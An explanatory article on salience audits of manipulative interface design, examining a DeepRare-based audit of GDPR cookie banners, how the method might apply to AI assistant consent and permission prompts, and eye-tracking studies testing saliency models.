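# Using visual salience scores to detect manipulative design in AI chat interfaces and consent prompts

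## What salience audits measure and what AI assistants ask users to agree to

A cookie banner asks website visitors for permission to collect their personal data. A common design puts "Accept all" in white letters on a solid dark button and "Reject" beside it in thin grey letters with no button. Both options are clearly visible and take one click, but "Accept all" stands out more. To measure part of this difference, an auditor can run a screenshot through a program that estimates how strongly each option draws the eye, then compare the two scores.

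Such a comparison is a salience audit. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) audited the banners of real websites. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that provide them, also ask users for permission to train future models on their conversations, keep what they have told the assistant, read their mailboxes, or run commands on their computers. Nobody appears to have published a salience audit of an assistant, so applying the method to them is still a proposal. Whether it would work depends on what a salience score means and what the assistants' requests look like.

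### Dark patterns and prominent buttons

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, deceives or pressures people into choices they might not make if informed and free to choose. One example is a shop's countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero. Harry Brignull, a user experience specialist, introduced the term in 2010. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from research papers, official reports and legislation. Some require that the designer intended the effect, while eight don't mention the designer. Only some require harm to the user.

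The disagreement over intent matters in practice to anyone who audits from screenshots, because a screenshot doesn't show what the designer intended. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Ye reports in *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs*, covers practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A definition based on effects removes the need to prove intent, but a screenshot doesn't show a design's effect on people's choices either.

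Aesthetic manipulation is a dark pattern that makes the option the company prefers look more prominent than the alternatives. *AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ticket purchase in which the word "Continue", which may lead to paying for a seat, is much larger than "skip seat selection", which leads to a free seat that the system assigns. Some taxonomies also apply the term to emotive pictures and trick questions. Grossman and colleagues use it only for an "accept" button that is more prominent than the other buttons, and measuring prominence can address only this narrower sense.

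Two other dark patterns often occur on the same screens, and both can work even when every button has the same size and colour. The first is obstruction, which makes an option harder to reach. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* shows a cookie banner from the news site HuffPost on which clicking "OK" gave consent at once, while refusing started at "Manage Options" and took seven screens. The second uses a default, a setting that applies unless the person changes it, such as a newsletter box that is already ticked.

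### Salience, and the software that predicts it

Visual salience is how strongly part of an image draws the eye, as one red coat does among grey ones. *Visual Salience* (Itti, 2007) describes it as a perceptual quality that makes some items stand out from their neighbours. *Computational models* (Itti and Borji, 2015) says that salience arises from an object, its surroundings and the viewer's visual system, and warns against treating it as a physical property of the object. A colour-blind person and a person with ordinary colour vision can therefore find different things conspicuous in the same scene. A button in an interface also has no fixed salience. The same dark button stands out much more on a white page than on a black one, so an app's light and dark modes could give different results for the same prompt.

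A saliency model is software that predicts how much attention each pixel of an image will attract. A web designer might run a draft shop page through one to see whether the product photo or the discount badge is more likely to catch a visitor's eye. The output is a saliency map, a grid of scores that can be shown as a brightness image.

Itti and Borji explain how the early models produce the salience map. The program first makes several feature maps, each recording one simple property across the whole image: contrast in brightness, contrast between certain colours, or the direction of edges. It then weights these maps and adds them together. For example, suppose a black screen is covered with white bars, all slanted except one that is upright. Every bar produces an equally strong response in the brightness map, so that map doesn't distinguish between them and the program gives it little weight.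 Only the upright bar produces a strong response in the map for vertical edges, so that map gets a high weight and the upright bar appears bright in the result.

A related family of models works with rarity. If p(F) is the probability of finding a visual feature F in the image, the feature's information is

I(F) = −log p(F)

and the model scores rare features higher. With logarithms to base 2, a colour that fills half the image carries 1 bit of information and a colour that fills one sixty-fourth of it carries 6. A small dark button on a pale page does well on this measure because dark pixels are scarce there.

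The salience score lets an auditor compare buttons by giving each interface element a single number, computed from the map's pixel values inside the element's outline. The salience gap is the percentage by which one option's score exceeds another's on the same screen. If "Accept all" scored 120 and "Reject" scored 100, the gap would be 20 percent.

None of this includes information about the person at the screen. Psychologists distinguish bottom-up attention, driven by features such as contrast, from top-down attention, driven by goals, habits and meaning. Theeuwes (2018), in *Visual Selection*, illustrates the first with a bright flashing light that people look at without meaning to, and the second with a search for lost keys. Colombo and Bruno, in *Can AI mimic human visual attention to assess e-commerce landing page engagement?*, apply the distinction to web pages. They say a shopper who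 wants a particular product will look for the search bar and the filters, even if something else is more conspicuous.

Researchers disagree about whether habit counts as "top-down" attention. Theeuwes reserves the term for deliberate acts of attention and treats the effects of past experience as a third influence, one that is fast and takes little effort. Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, reply that psychologists ordinarily use the term for any influence of context, learning or expectation, including habit. The broader usage is more convenient here because it covers everything that a purely bottom-up model omits. Theeuwes's point still matters for consent screens, because someone who has dismissed hundreds of cookie banners may go straight to where "Accept" usually is, without deciding to and without being drawn by its colour.

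### From a prominent button to a harmful choice

Suppose an audit finds a large salience gap in favour of "Accept all". It is tempting to conclude that the banner manipulates people into giving up their data, but that conclusion runs together four claims:

1. The button stands out.
2. People look at it.
3. People choose it because it stands out.
4. The choice is against their interest.

A saliency model gives direct evidence only that the button stands out, and this evidence is a prediction that can be wrong.

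To learn whether people look at the button, researchers have to track their gaze. Itti and Borji note that most models end with the salience map and don't describe how eyes would then move across the image. People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes. Gaze depends on more than the image, too. Borji, Sihite and Itti (2013) point out in *What stands out in a scene?* that many top-down factors influence where people fixate. For example, a visitor who is determined to refuse cookies will search for the grey "Reject" button and find it.

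People click "Accept all" for many reasons, such as wanting the banner gone or not minding cookies, so showing that prominence causes the choice requires a comparison. Researchers can isolate the effect of prominence by randomly showing people either the original banner or a version with equally prominent buttons, then comparing acceptance rates. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* discusses how hard it can be to choose that neutral version and how large a difference should count. Under one proposal it reports, a design is a dark pattern if it more than doubles the share of people who accept. That threshold applies to behaviour, so a salience gap of 100 percent would not meet it, since a button with twice the score need not attract twice the clicks.

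Whether the choice harms people is a separate question, and partly a moral one. Someone who is happy to see targeted advertising can accept the cookies and, by her own standards, lose nothing. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* distinguishes several grounds for objecting to a design. An objection based on individual welfare requires evidence of a loss, such as money spent, private data given away, or time and effort wasted. Researchers can look for this by comparing people's choices with their stated preferences, but those preferences are unstable and hard to measure. An objection based on autonomy holds that a design can wrong people by obscuring a choice or making it burdensome, even if the outcome suits them. Someone who takes that view may object to a heavily lopsided banner without proof of harm, but they would still need evidence that the lopsidedness interferes with people's decisions,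 which a salience score does not provide.

### Where assistants ask

The cookie-banner method needs a still image that shows at least two options at once. An auditor must be able to outline each option and have some grounds for saying which one the company prefers. Which of an assistant's requests meet these conditions?

Prompts about terms and training data are the closest match to what salience audits measure. In these consent prompts, an assistant's provider asks a user to agree to data collection, data use or new terms. Anthropic showed one to users of its assistant Claude in 2025. The screen is static, the options have clear edges, and the provider's interest is fairly plain where it hopes to train on the conversations. However, such a screen may combine two questions. If a large "Accept" button refers to the new terms while a small switch controls training, the button and the switch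 are not two answers to the same question, and comparing them as if they were would be a mistake. An auditor would have to work out what each control does before scoring anything.

Memory and privacy settings look less like a banner. Many assistants can carry facts from one conversation into later ones, and their settings pages let users turn this off, delete what the assistant has stored or withdraw conversations from training. The usual control is a switch, which shows its current position and has no separate button for the other one, so there is no competing option for an auditor to outline. An auditor could still score how conspicuous the switch is against the rest of the page, or how conspicuous the settings link is in the main window. But the default setting and the number of clicks needed to reach it are at least as relevant, and a saliency map doesn't include either.

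Connecting an assistant to another service usually involves more than one screen. A user who wants help with email may first see the assistant's invitation to connect an account, and then a page from the email company that lists the access requested and offers to allow or cancel it. Connecting health records can work the same way. A saliency model could score each page, but the second comes from a different company with its own interests, so a prominent "Allow" there is weak evidence about the assistant's provider. Users also have to judge more than the buttons. The same button can grant access to one message or to fifteen years of correspondence, with the difference stated in a line of small type above it.

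AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks by using other software, send users permission requests while they work. In a permission request, the agent asks the user to approve an action, such as running a command, submitting a form, sending a message or deleting a folder, or to grant access to data or tools. The user can often allow the action once, allow all actions of that kind from then on, or refuse. In a graphical app, these choices may be buttons much like those on a consent banner. In a programmer's text terminal, they may be three lines of text in the same type, so a saliency model would find little difference between them.

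The company's preference is harder to identify in an agent's permission prompt than on a cookie banner, because the user also wants the task finished, and a prominent "Allow" may serve both. A cookie banner asks much the same question on every visit, but an agent may ask to read a file and, a minute later, use an identical prompt to ask to erase it. The salience gap would be the same both times, even though a careless click would do more harm the second time.

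Requests and recommendations also appear in the conversation itself. An assistant discussing a user's tiredness might write that it could be more specific if it saw the results of a recent blood test. It might recommend a paid plan, or suggest connecting a calendar just after the user has complained of a missed appointment. This is conversational steering, influence through what an assistant says and when, not through layout. The suggestion has the same typeface as the rest of the reply, and the user declines it by simply carrying on, so there is no second option to put an outline around. A spoken conversation has no image at all. Some cases are mixed, such as a reply that ends in a small card with "Connect" and "Not now" buttons. An auditor could score the two buttons, but the score would leave out the wording of the paragraph above them, which gives the user the reason to press one.

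## How cookie banners were scored for salience, and what the audit found

Researchers developed this method on cookie banners. Grossman and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology visited 2,579 websites between 16 and 23 December 2024. They released a preprint of their audit in October 2025 and published it in May 2026 at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media.

Grossman and colleagues wanted to know what websites do once regulators have stopped the cruder tactics. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires most sites that collect personal data to obtain consent, and for years many banners made refusal hard by leaving "Reject" off the first screen. When Utz and colleagues checked 1,000 EU websites in 2018, only 3.2 percent of the banners offered "Accept" and "Reject" side by side. By December 2024, Grossman and colleagues found both buttons on 60.6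 percent of the banners that EU sites showed to EU visitors. They attribute the increase to court rulings and fines, including those that France's data protection authority imposed on Google and Meta in December 2021. But a site that has to show a "Reject" button can still make it faint, which can't be detected by counting buttons.

### The contrast rule

*Measure cookie setting behaviour of web pages showing cookie privacy warnings* (Kirkman, 2022) describes a program that finds cookie banners and checks them for ten dark patterns. Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods published a version of it in 2023 as DarkDialogs. To test for a highlighted "Accept" button, the program converts a picture of each button to greyscale and averages the pixel values, which range from 0 for black to 255 for white. A button counts as light if its average is above 170 and dark otherwise. The program flags the banner if "Accept"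 is dark and the alternatives are light.

This method is practical to run on thousands of sites. Kirkman found the pattern on 32.8 percent of the banners on the 500 most visited websites, on 20.4 percent in a random sample of 500 sites, and on 15.4 percent in a random sample of 10,000. The cut-off of 170 came from trial and error during development, and Kirkman says it needs further work.

The program flags a banner only when "Accept" counts as dark and "Reject" counts as light. If "Accept" averages 165 in greyscale and "Reject" 175, the two look nearly identical, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the program flags the banner. If "Accept" averages 20 and "Reject" 168, the difference is glaring, but the program passes the banner because both count as dark. A bright yellow "Accept" button averages about 226, so it counts as light and can never trigger a flag, however much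 it stands out. On a dark page, the light button usually stands out more, but the rule still treats the dark one as more prominent. The rule also doesn't account for the buttons' size or position.

In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) surveyed 14,000 websites with a new detector but kept the greyscale test, with its threshold of about 170, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

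An alternative is to train a program to recognise dark patterns from many labelled banners. Soe, Teixeira Santos and Slavkovik (2022), in *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners*, tried a version of this with banners from 300 news websites and consider the result negative. The program's accuracy was modest, and its training labels were unreliable because human reviewers had often disagreed about which dark pattern a banner contained. Some of the inputs also required a person to look at the banner, and that person could have judged it directly.

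Salience scoring avoids the labelling problem because the auditor needs no examples of manipulation, only an estimate of how much each button stands out.

### Collecting and sorting the banners

Grossman and colleagues sampled sites from Tranco, a website popularity ranking that researchers often use. They took the top 1,000 sites worldwide and another 1,000 at random, then the top 500 and a random 500 from sites with EU or UK domain endings. Removing 44 duplicates and 377 sites that didn't respond left 2,579. A program visited each site once through a connection in Paris and once through one in New York, and saved a screenshot of the first page.

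One team member then sorted every picture by hand, twice, into 17 types of banner. Two doctoral students independently labelled 200 of the sites, and the three agreed very closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The salience results concern 894 banners that the team classed as compliant. These offer "Accept", "Reject" and a way to "Manage" detailed preferences. The team judged compliance from the options on the screen and didn't test whether clicking "Reject" stopped the tracking. They also included banners whose only "Reject" button sits in an upper corner or just outside the banner, a layout they rated as only likely to comply.

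The 894 banners come from fewer than 894 websites. The Paris visits account for 591 and the New York visits for 303, and a site that showed a compliant banner on both visits counts twice.

### How DeepRare scores a pixel

The team scored the screenshots with DeepRare, a saliency model. *Visual Attention* (Mancas, Kong and Gosselin, 2020) introduced the model, and *DeepRare* (Kong, Mancas and colleagues, 2021) revised it. It relies on the idea from the previous section that rare features attract attention, but it detects rare values inside an image-recognition network rather than rare colours in the image itself.

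That network is VGG16, which was trained to classify objects using a large collection of photographs called ImageNet. VGG16 passes an image through 13 convolutional layers. Each layer applies many small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Filters in the early layers respond to features such as edges and colours, and those in later layers to more complex shapes such as faces and lettering. The 13 layers form five blocks, with 64 maps per layer in the first block, then 128, 256, 512 and 512, for a total of 4,224 maps per screenshot. DeepRare discards the last part of the network, which names the object, and processes the maps in four steps.

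**Rarity within each map.** The program sorts the values in a feature map into 11 bins and finds p(i), the share of values that fall in bin i. Every position in that bin gets a rarity by the same formula as before:

R(i) = −log p(i)

If a solid button covers 1 percent of a page and a feature map responds only to the button, the button gets a rarity of 6.64 bits and the other 99 percent of the map gets 0.01.

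**Fusion within each layer.** The program adds up the rarity maps of a layer, but gives each one a weight of

w = (max R − mean R)²

In the example, the mean rarity is about 0.08, so the map's weight is (6.64 − 0.08)², or about 43. If a map's values are split evenly between two bins, every position has a rarity of 1 bit, so the maximum equals the mean and the weight is zero. The formula gives more weight to maps in which a small area differs sharply from everything else.

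**Fusion within each block.** The same weighting combines the layers of each block, which leaves five maps.

**Summing and scaling.** The program adds the five maps together and rescales the result to run from 0 to 255.

The scaling makes each score relative to the rest of the screenshot, so a score of 160 means little unless it is compared with the scores of other buttons in the same screenshot.

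Grossman and colleagues chose DeepRare mainly because it needs no eye-tracking data. Most recent saliency models learn from records of where people looked, and nobody had such records for a large set of cookie banners. Mancas and colleagues also argue that models trained on these records mostly learn which objects people like to look at, such as faces and text, and do badly at spotting what is unusual in a picture.

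The tests partly support this. Kong and colleagues tried several models on artificial patterns in which one item differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size. They followed each saliency map from its brightest point to the next brightest, and so on. DeepRare reached the odd item within 15 steps in 85 percent of the patterns, against 30 percent for a model trained on gaze. On everyday photographs, DeepRare's maps correlated less closely with people's gaze (0.59) than those of a leading trained model (0.77). DeepRare's correlation rose to 0.66 when the team gave it extra information about things like people and text, which they take as evidence that the standard version lacks top-down information.

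A cookie banner shares features with both kinds of test image. It contains a few flat shapes, one of which may differ from the rest, and words that people read. None of the four image collections in these tests consisted of interfaces.

### From pixels to a button score

A person draws a box around each button with a labelling tool, and the program takes the average and the maximum of the pixel values inside. A pale button with one striking icon might have a high maximum but a low average. Grossman and colleagues normalise both numbers and add them.

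Their example is the banner on washingtonpost.com. The simplest reading of "normalise" is to divide by 255, so that each part runs from 0 to 1 and the total from 0 to 2. The last column shows their published figures normalised this way.

| Button | Average | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 161.6 | 255 | 1.634 |
| Reject | 160.9 | 252 | 1.619 |
| Manage | 84.5 | 169 | 0.994 |

The maximum of 255 means that the most salient pixel on the page lies inside the "Accept" button. "Accept" scores 64 percent higher than "Manage" but only 0.9 percent higher than "Reject". The team flags a banner only if "Accept" beats every other button by at least 7 percent, so this one passes. That seems right, since "Accept" and "Reject" are similar dark buttons and only "Manage" is paler.

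Requiring "Accept" to outscore every other button misses some imbalanced banners. For example, a banner might show "Accept" and "Manage" in the same solid blue and "Reject" in thin grey text. This banner passes because "Accept" doesn't outscore "Manage", even though "Accept" is more prominent than "Reject", which is the imbalance the audit was meant to detect. Comparing "Accept" directly with "Reject" would catch it.

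Small differences such as the 0.9 percent could also be noise in DeepRare's output. To reduce it, the team scored 32 slightly altered copies of each screenshot and averaged the results. Each copy has an even chance of undergoing each of five changes:

- a shift of up to 15 pixels in each direction
- a left-right flip
- a top-bottom flip
- a change of up to 2 percent in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation
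- a slight blur

The blur can hardly have affected the scores, because its standard deviation was at most 0.02 pixels, which gives neighbouring pixels a weight of practically zero. The flips probably affected more than the noise. The team mentions that placing "Accept" above "Reject" might be a subtle tactic, but about half the copies were upside down, so a button can't gain much in the average simply from being on top.

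### Where the 7 percent comes from

Without a threshold, any banner where "Accept" scored even slightly higher would count as manipulative. Grossman and colleagues wanted to count only differences a person could notice, so they used Weber's law. Under this law, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of its starting level. If people can just tell a 102-gram weight from a 100-gram one, they will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200.

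Nobody has measured that proportion for visual salience. The team therefore used published values for other visual tasks, which range from 1.6 percent for contrast to 6.8 percent for the apparent size of an object, and set their threshold just above the highest.

Weber's law describes people, but the 7 percent applies to a program's output. As evidence that salience follows the law, the team cites *Quantifying object salience by equating distractor effects* (Huang and Pashler, 2005). That study used response times to measure an object's salience by how much it distracted people searching for something else. DeepRare's scores come from logarithms, squared weights and a rescaling, so there is no particular reason why a 7 percent step on that scale should match a 7 percent step in distraction, or in anything else that people experience.

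The way the score is calculated also affects the size of the gap between buttons. Kong and colleagues found that smoothing their finished maps and then squaring every value improved the match with gaze. Squaring keeps the buttons in the same order but widens the gaps between them. For two evenly coloured buttons, a gap of 3.4 percent becomes 7 percent. Grossman and colleagues describe the DeepRare steps as ending with the sum and the scaling, and don't mention squaring. Anyone who repeats the audit with a different setting could get a different count from the same screenshots.

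Adding the maximum has the opposite effect. If "Accept" averages 160 and "Reject" averages 139, the gap is 15 percent. But if each also contains a pixel close to 255, their combined scores are about 1.63 and 1.55, so the gap shrinks to 5 percent and the banner passes.

The team checked how the results depend on the threshold by recounting the flagged banners at every level up to 10 percent. Two examples guided their choice of threshold. One banner formats its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons identically, yet "Accept" scored 0.15 percent higher, so a threshold of zero would wrongly flag it. Another plainly highlights "Accept", but the button scored only 8.6 percent above the other two, so a threshold of 9 percent would miss it.

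These examples rule out extreme thresholds, but a threshold of 2 percent would fit both as well as 7 percent does. Blatant highlighting scored only 8.6 percent in the second example, so other banners with clear highlighting may well fall below 7. Finding out how often that happens would require asking people which button stands out in a sample of the banners and comparing their answers with the flags, which the audit did not do. The team invites later users to choose stricter or looser thresholds, or to flag a banner when either the average or the maximum differs by 7 percent.

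### What the audit found

"Accept" scored at least 7 percent higher in salience than every other button on 38.0 percent of the compliant banners. This table gives the same share for each button, and the last row gives the share of banners on which no button led by that margin.

| Most salient button | EU sites | Non-EU sites | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 42.4% | 28.6% | 38.0% |
| Reject | 7.2% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
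| Manage | 5.2% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| No clear winner | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

The rows for "Reject" and "Manage" are useful because few websites have a reason to steer visitors towards either. Grossman and colleagues attribute most cases where one of these options stands out to accident. For instance, a menu of detailed choices is large and conspicuous whether or not anyone wants people to use it. The researchers add that accidents can favour "Accept" as well.

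If accidents were about as likely to favour "Accept" as either of the other buttons, they would explain around 7 percent of the banners, leaving about 31 percent with a more systematic cause. This estimate is rough because the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some sites may highlight "Reject" on purpose, which would make true accidents rarer. Designers also routinely give the main button on any screen a solid colour, and a designer who does this out of habit will favour "Accept" without intending to manipulate anyone.

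#### More flags than the contrast rule

When the team also ran the DarkDialogs rule on the same 894 banners, it flagged 27.0 percent. The team concludes that earlier studies underestimated how common aesthetic manipulation is, because those studies looked only for highlighting.

The two published percentages correspond to 340 banners flagged by the salience score and 241 by the contrast rule. The team tested the difference with McNemar's test, which depends only on the banners where the two methods disagree, and reported a value of 57.51. With the usual correction for small counts, the only split that fits this value is 133 banners flagged by the salience score alone and 34 by the contrast rule alone. Both methods flagged another 207.

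The newer method did not flag 34 banners that the contrast rule did, about one in seven of that rule's total. On these banners, "Accept" was dark and the alternatives were light. Some may be false alarms from a crude rule, like the buttons at 165 and 175, while others may be cases of real highlighting that fell short of 7 percent. The 133 banners that only the newer method flagged may be lopsided in ways the contrast rule is too blunt to detect, or they may be ones that no visitor would find lopsided. Nobody has checked these extra flags against what people see, so the higher count doesn't show that the newer method is more accurate.

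#### More on EU sites

Compliant banners on EU sites favoured "Accept" about one and a half times as often as those on non-EU sites. Grossman and colleagues suggest that the law may be part of the reason, because a site that can no longer hide its "Reject" button has more to gain from making it less noticeable.

That is plausible, and a second analysis points the same way. When the team compared buttons within each website, "Reject" scored significantly lower than "Accept" on EU sites but not on non-EU sites. However, the comparison covers only banners that offer a real choice. Of the banners that non-EU sites showed US visitors, 63.0 percent were non-compliant, most often because they made refusing cookies difficult or impossible, and the comparison excluded all of these. The finding that EU sites rely on prominence more often therefore applies only to banners with a "Reject" button, and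 doesn't show that EU sites treat their visitors worse overall.

The visitor's location seems to matter less than the raw rates suggest. New York visits had a higher rate of flagged banners than Paris visits, 44.6 percent against 34.7 percent, but non-EU sites rarely showed New York visitors a compliant banner. Judging by the percentages for each group, only 35 of the 303 New York banners came from non-EU sites, compared with 248 of the 591 Paris banners. The New York group was therefore mostly banners from EU sites, which were flagged more often anyway. In the within-website analysis, no effect involving the visitor's location was statistically significant.

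### Which design features raise the score

Because a flag doesn't show why "Accept" stands out, Grossman and colleagues measured the buttons on 1,621 banners with at least two buttons and ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature contributes when the others stay the same. They used the original screenshots this time because changing a picture's brightness would interfere with measuring it.

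The regression also includes a separate term for each website. Some pages have a huge logo or photograph that lowers the score of every button on the banner. The separate terms account for such differences, so the regression compares buttons on the same site.

Salience runs from 0 to 1. For features that vary by degree, each figure is the change in salience when the feature increases by one standard deviation. For features that are either present or absent, it is the difference in salience between buttons with the feature and buttons without it.

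| Feature of the button | Change in salience |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the banner | +0.105 |
| Distance from the centre of the page | −0.084 |
| Distance from the centre of the banner | +0.022 |
| Brightness | −0.010 |
| Size | +0.007 |
| In an upper corner of the banner | −0.157 |
| Styled as a link | −0.074 |
| A list of choices instead of a button | −0.051 |
| Hidden in the banner's text | −0.023 (not significant) |

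Contrast has the largest effect of the continuous features, which supports the older focus on highlighting, but position matters nearly as much. A button one standard deviation farther from the middle of the page loses most of what it would gain from one standard deviation more contrast. Within the banner, buttons farther from the middle score higher, and the team suspects this is because text crowds the ones near the middle. A website could therefore give "Accept" and "Reject" the same colours and still lower the score of "Reject" by moving it to a corner or turning it into a link. The contrast rule would not detect the move to a corner.

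The tiny effect of size is surprising, because enlarging a button is an obvious way to promote it. The team points out that links, corner buttons and hidden buttons also tend to be small, so the effects reported for those features may include some of the effect of size. Another possible explanation is the scoring method, which bases a button's score on an average and a maximum from the saliency map. Doubling a button's area doesn't change its score if nothing else in the map changes. People may well notice the bigger button more, so the score could be missing a real effect of size.

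The full regression accounts for 83.5 percent of the variance in the scores. The website terms alone account for 51.8 percent, and adding only brightness and contrast raises this to 77 percent. Position, size, link styling and the other variables add the last 6.5 points.

Those points support Grossman and colleagues' claim that their method is more comprehensive than a check for highlighting, but they also show how much DeepRare's output depends on contrast. The regression measures contrast on a continuous scale against the banner's own background, whereas the DarkDialogs rule sorts buttons into light and dark at a fixed threshold. Some of the 133 extra flags may therefore come from measuring contrast better, with position and styling playing little part. A short program that computed each button's contrast with its banner might find many of the same cases without a neural network. The audit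 didn't include that comparison, which would be easy to make.

All of these figures also describe what changes DeepRare's score. The team's conclusion that button placement should count as a form of aesthetic manipulation depends on the model responding to placement as people do.

### Why the team didn't test people

Earlier researchers had mostly studied prominence by showing people different banners and recording what they clicked. Grossman and colleagues give several reasons for scoring the buttons directly. Many of the experiments were small. Participants have seen so many banners with no real choice that they may click "Accept" out of habit, which makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of the design's effect. They may also share data more freely in a study because they trust the researchers to protect it. An experimenter can also test only a few designs. One study highlighted the "Accept"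 button only in blue, while buttons on real websites vary in colour, text and format.

The last reason is a strong one because the audit's purpose was to measure how often real sites favour "Accept". That requires data from real sites, and nobody could run an experiment on every banner on the web.

If people click "Accept" out of habit, whatever the banner looks like, then the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how prominent the button is. That supports the team's decision to score the button directly, but such a habit would also mean that prominence had little effect on what people clicked. The score leaves habit out of the measurement, but visitors may still be clicking out of habit.

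The audit didn't use eye-tracking either, and Grossman and colleagues leave that to future work. They have released their screenshots and suggest that other researchers record people's gaze on them. This would be expensive, but it would also provide the data to train a saliency model specifically on cookie banners.

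## Eye-tracking tests of whether saliency models predict where people look

Grossman and colleagues had no gaze data to check their scores against. Other researchers have recorded where people look on phone apps, webpages and consent screens, and some have used the recordings to test saliency models other than DeepRare. Their results suggest how far an auditor can trust such a model on an interface.

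### Checking a map against gaze

The eye trackers in the studies below estimate, 60 or 250 times a second, where on a screen a person is looking. Software then picks out fixations, the periods of roughly a quarter of a second when the eyes hold still. Researchers pool many people's fixations on the same picture and check whether the saliency map is bright where they fall.

The most common measure of how well a model predicts fixations is AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pixel that people fixated higher than a randomly chosen pixel they didn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

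Suppose a screen has seven pixels. People fixated three, which the model scored at 200, 150 and 60, and ignored four, which it scored at 180, 100, 50 and 20. Pairing each fixated pixel with each ignored one gives 12 pairs. The pixel at 200 outscores all four ignored pixels, the one at 150 outscores three, and the one at 60 outscores two. The fixated pixel has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the model's AUC is 0.75.

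AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every value in the map widens the salience gaps but leaves AUC unchanged, so a high AUC can't justify a 7 percent threshold, or any other. Researchers usually also report the map's correlation with a blurred map of the fixations, and that correlation does depend on the values.

AUC is also computed over the whole screen, so a model that scores everything printed above everything blank can do well on it and still fail to predict which of two buttons people look at first. Jiang, Leiva and colleagues (2023) found in *UEyes* that every model they tested erred mainly by marking too much of the screen as salient, and they note that AUC penalizes this error only lightly.

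### Where people look on a screen

In *Understanding Visual Saliency in Mobile User Interfaces*, Leiva, Xue and colleagues (2020) showed 30 people 193 screenshots of Chinese-language phone apps. Each screenshot appeared for 3.5 seconds on a desktop monitor, at a distance that matched the visual angle of a phone. The participants had no task except to look.

The top-left quarter of the screen drew 43.3 percent of fixations and the bottom-right quarter 13.1 percent. Of the fixations that landed on a labelled element, 30.9 percent were on text and 22.4 percent on images. Faces attracted gaze too, but when a picture contained both a face and text, people looked closer to the text. Leiva and colleagues think that people have learned where designers put useful things, such as logos and headings, and look there first.

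The study found no significant effect of colour or size, but its tests provide only weak evidence against a method that relies on one button having a stronger colour than another. For colour, it compared the brightness of the places people fixated on with that of the places they didn't. Saliency models respond to contrast, and a black button on a white page is very conspicuous despite being dark. The study also used Bartlett's test, which checks whether two groups are equally spread out and can miss a difference between their averages.

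The size result has a similar problem. Leiva and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between an element's area and its number of fixations. They also report a correlation of −0.39 for an element's proportions as non-significant, although a correlation that strong would normally be significant with more than about 25 data points. They therefore probably compared averages for their 16 types of element, such as icons and pop-ups, which is weak evidence about whether enlarging one button draws more looks to it.

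Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 62 people and 1,980 screenshots divided equally among webpages, desktop software, mobile apps and posters. Each image appeared for seven seconds. The top-left quarter again drew the most fixations, and text drew more than images. They found no effect of brightness either, using the same test.

Gaze patterns also differed by type of interface. On desktop software, gaze clustered just above the centre and near the top-left corner. On webpages, people's eyes made longer jumps from left to right. On mobile screens, people looked at a smaller share of the elements and returned to them less often. Most of the text was in English, and the researchers suspect that some of the rightward movement comes from reading. Neither study shows where people look on an interface in Arabic or Hebrew.

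DeepRare seems to favour the middle of the page instead, since buttons in the banner audit scored higher there. If people do look first at the left-hand button of a pair, the audit's main scores would largely not reflect this, because they are averages over flipped copies of each screenshot.

### Meaning or salience

The tendency to look at text and faces is part of a wider dispute about what guides the eyes. Henderson and Hayes (2017), in *Meaning-based guidance of attention in scenes as revealed by meaning maps*, cut photographs into small overlapping patches and asked people to rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. They averaged the ratings to make a "meaning map" of each photograph. Meaning maps and saliency maps overlap because meaningful objects usually have edges and contrast too, which makes the two hard to compare. They found that meaning predicted gaze better than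 GBVS, an older saliency model, and that salience added little once they had accounted for the overlap.

Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues replied in *Cognition* in 2021 that DeepGaze II, a deep network trained on gaze data, predicted fixations better than the meaning maps did, so beating GBVS had been too easy a test. In scenes containing an object that didn't belong, people looked at it more than at an ordinary object in the same place, but neither the meaning maps nor DeepGaze II predicted the increase. The team concluded that both methods pick up visual features that tend to go with meaning rather than meaning itself.

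Henderson and colleagues answered that raters had seen each patch on its own. The maps therefore measure each patch's local meaning and were not designed to measure whether an object suits its surroundings.

Much of the disagreement is about which view the deep networks support. If a network trained on gaze counts as a saliency model, salience predicts gaze very well. But He, Borji and colleagues (2018), in *What Catches the Eye?*, examined what such networks respond to and found evidence that salience, as people experience it, probably involves high-level semantic knowledge as well as simple visual cues. If so, the networks' success doesn't support the view that contrast and colour guide the eyes.

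DeepRare falls between the two camps, since it looks for rarity among features that a network learned for recognising objects. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a photograph contains one cake unlike the others, which the network's deepest layers single out but its early layers do not. The model can therefore detect more than unusual colours, but it doesn't account for what "Reject" means to someone who wants to refuse. Neither would a meaning map built from other people's ratings.

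### What a highlight does

The studies so far recorded gaze on unaltered designs, so text, position and colour all varied together. Das, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting Focus with HCEye*, changed one thing at a time. On each of 150 webpages, they put a yellow box with a red border around an area that earlier viewers had mostly ignored. Their 27 participants saw each page for five seconds with either no box, a permanent box, or a box that appeared after three seconds.

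People looked at the area 55.2 percent more often with the permanent box and 62.2 percent more often with the box that appeared suddenly, although the sudden box was on screen for only two seconds. They also spent nearly twice as long looking at the highlighted area as at the part of the page that was otherwise most eye-catching, and they explored less of the rest of the page.

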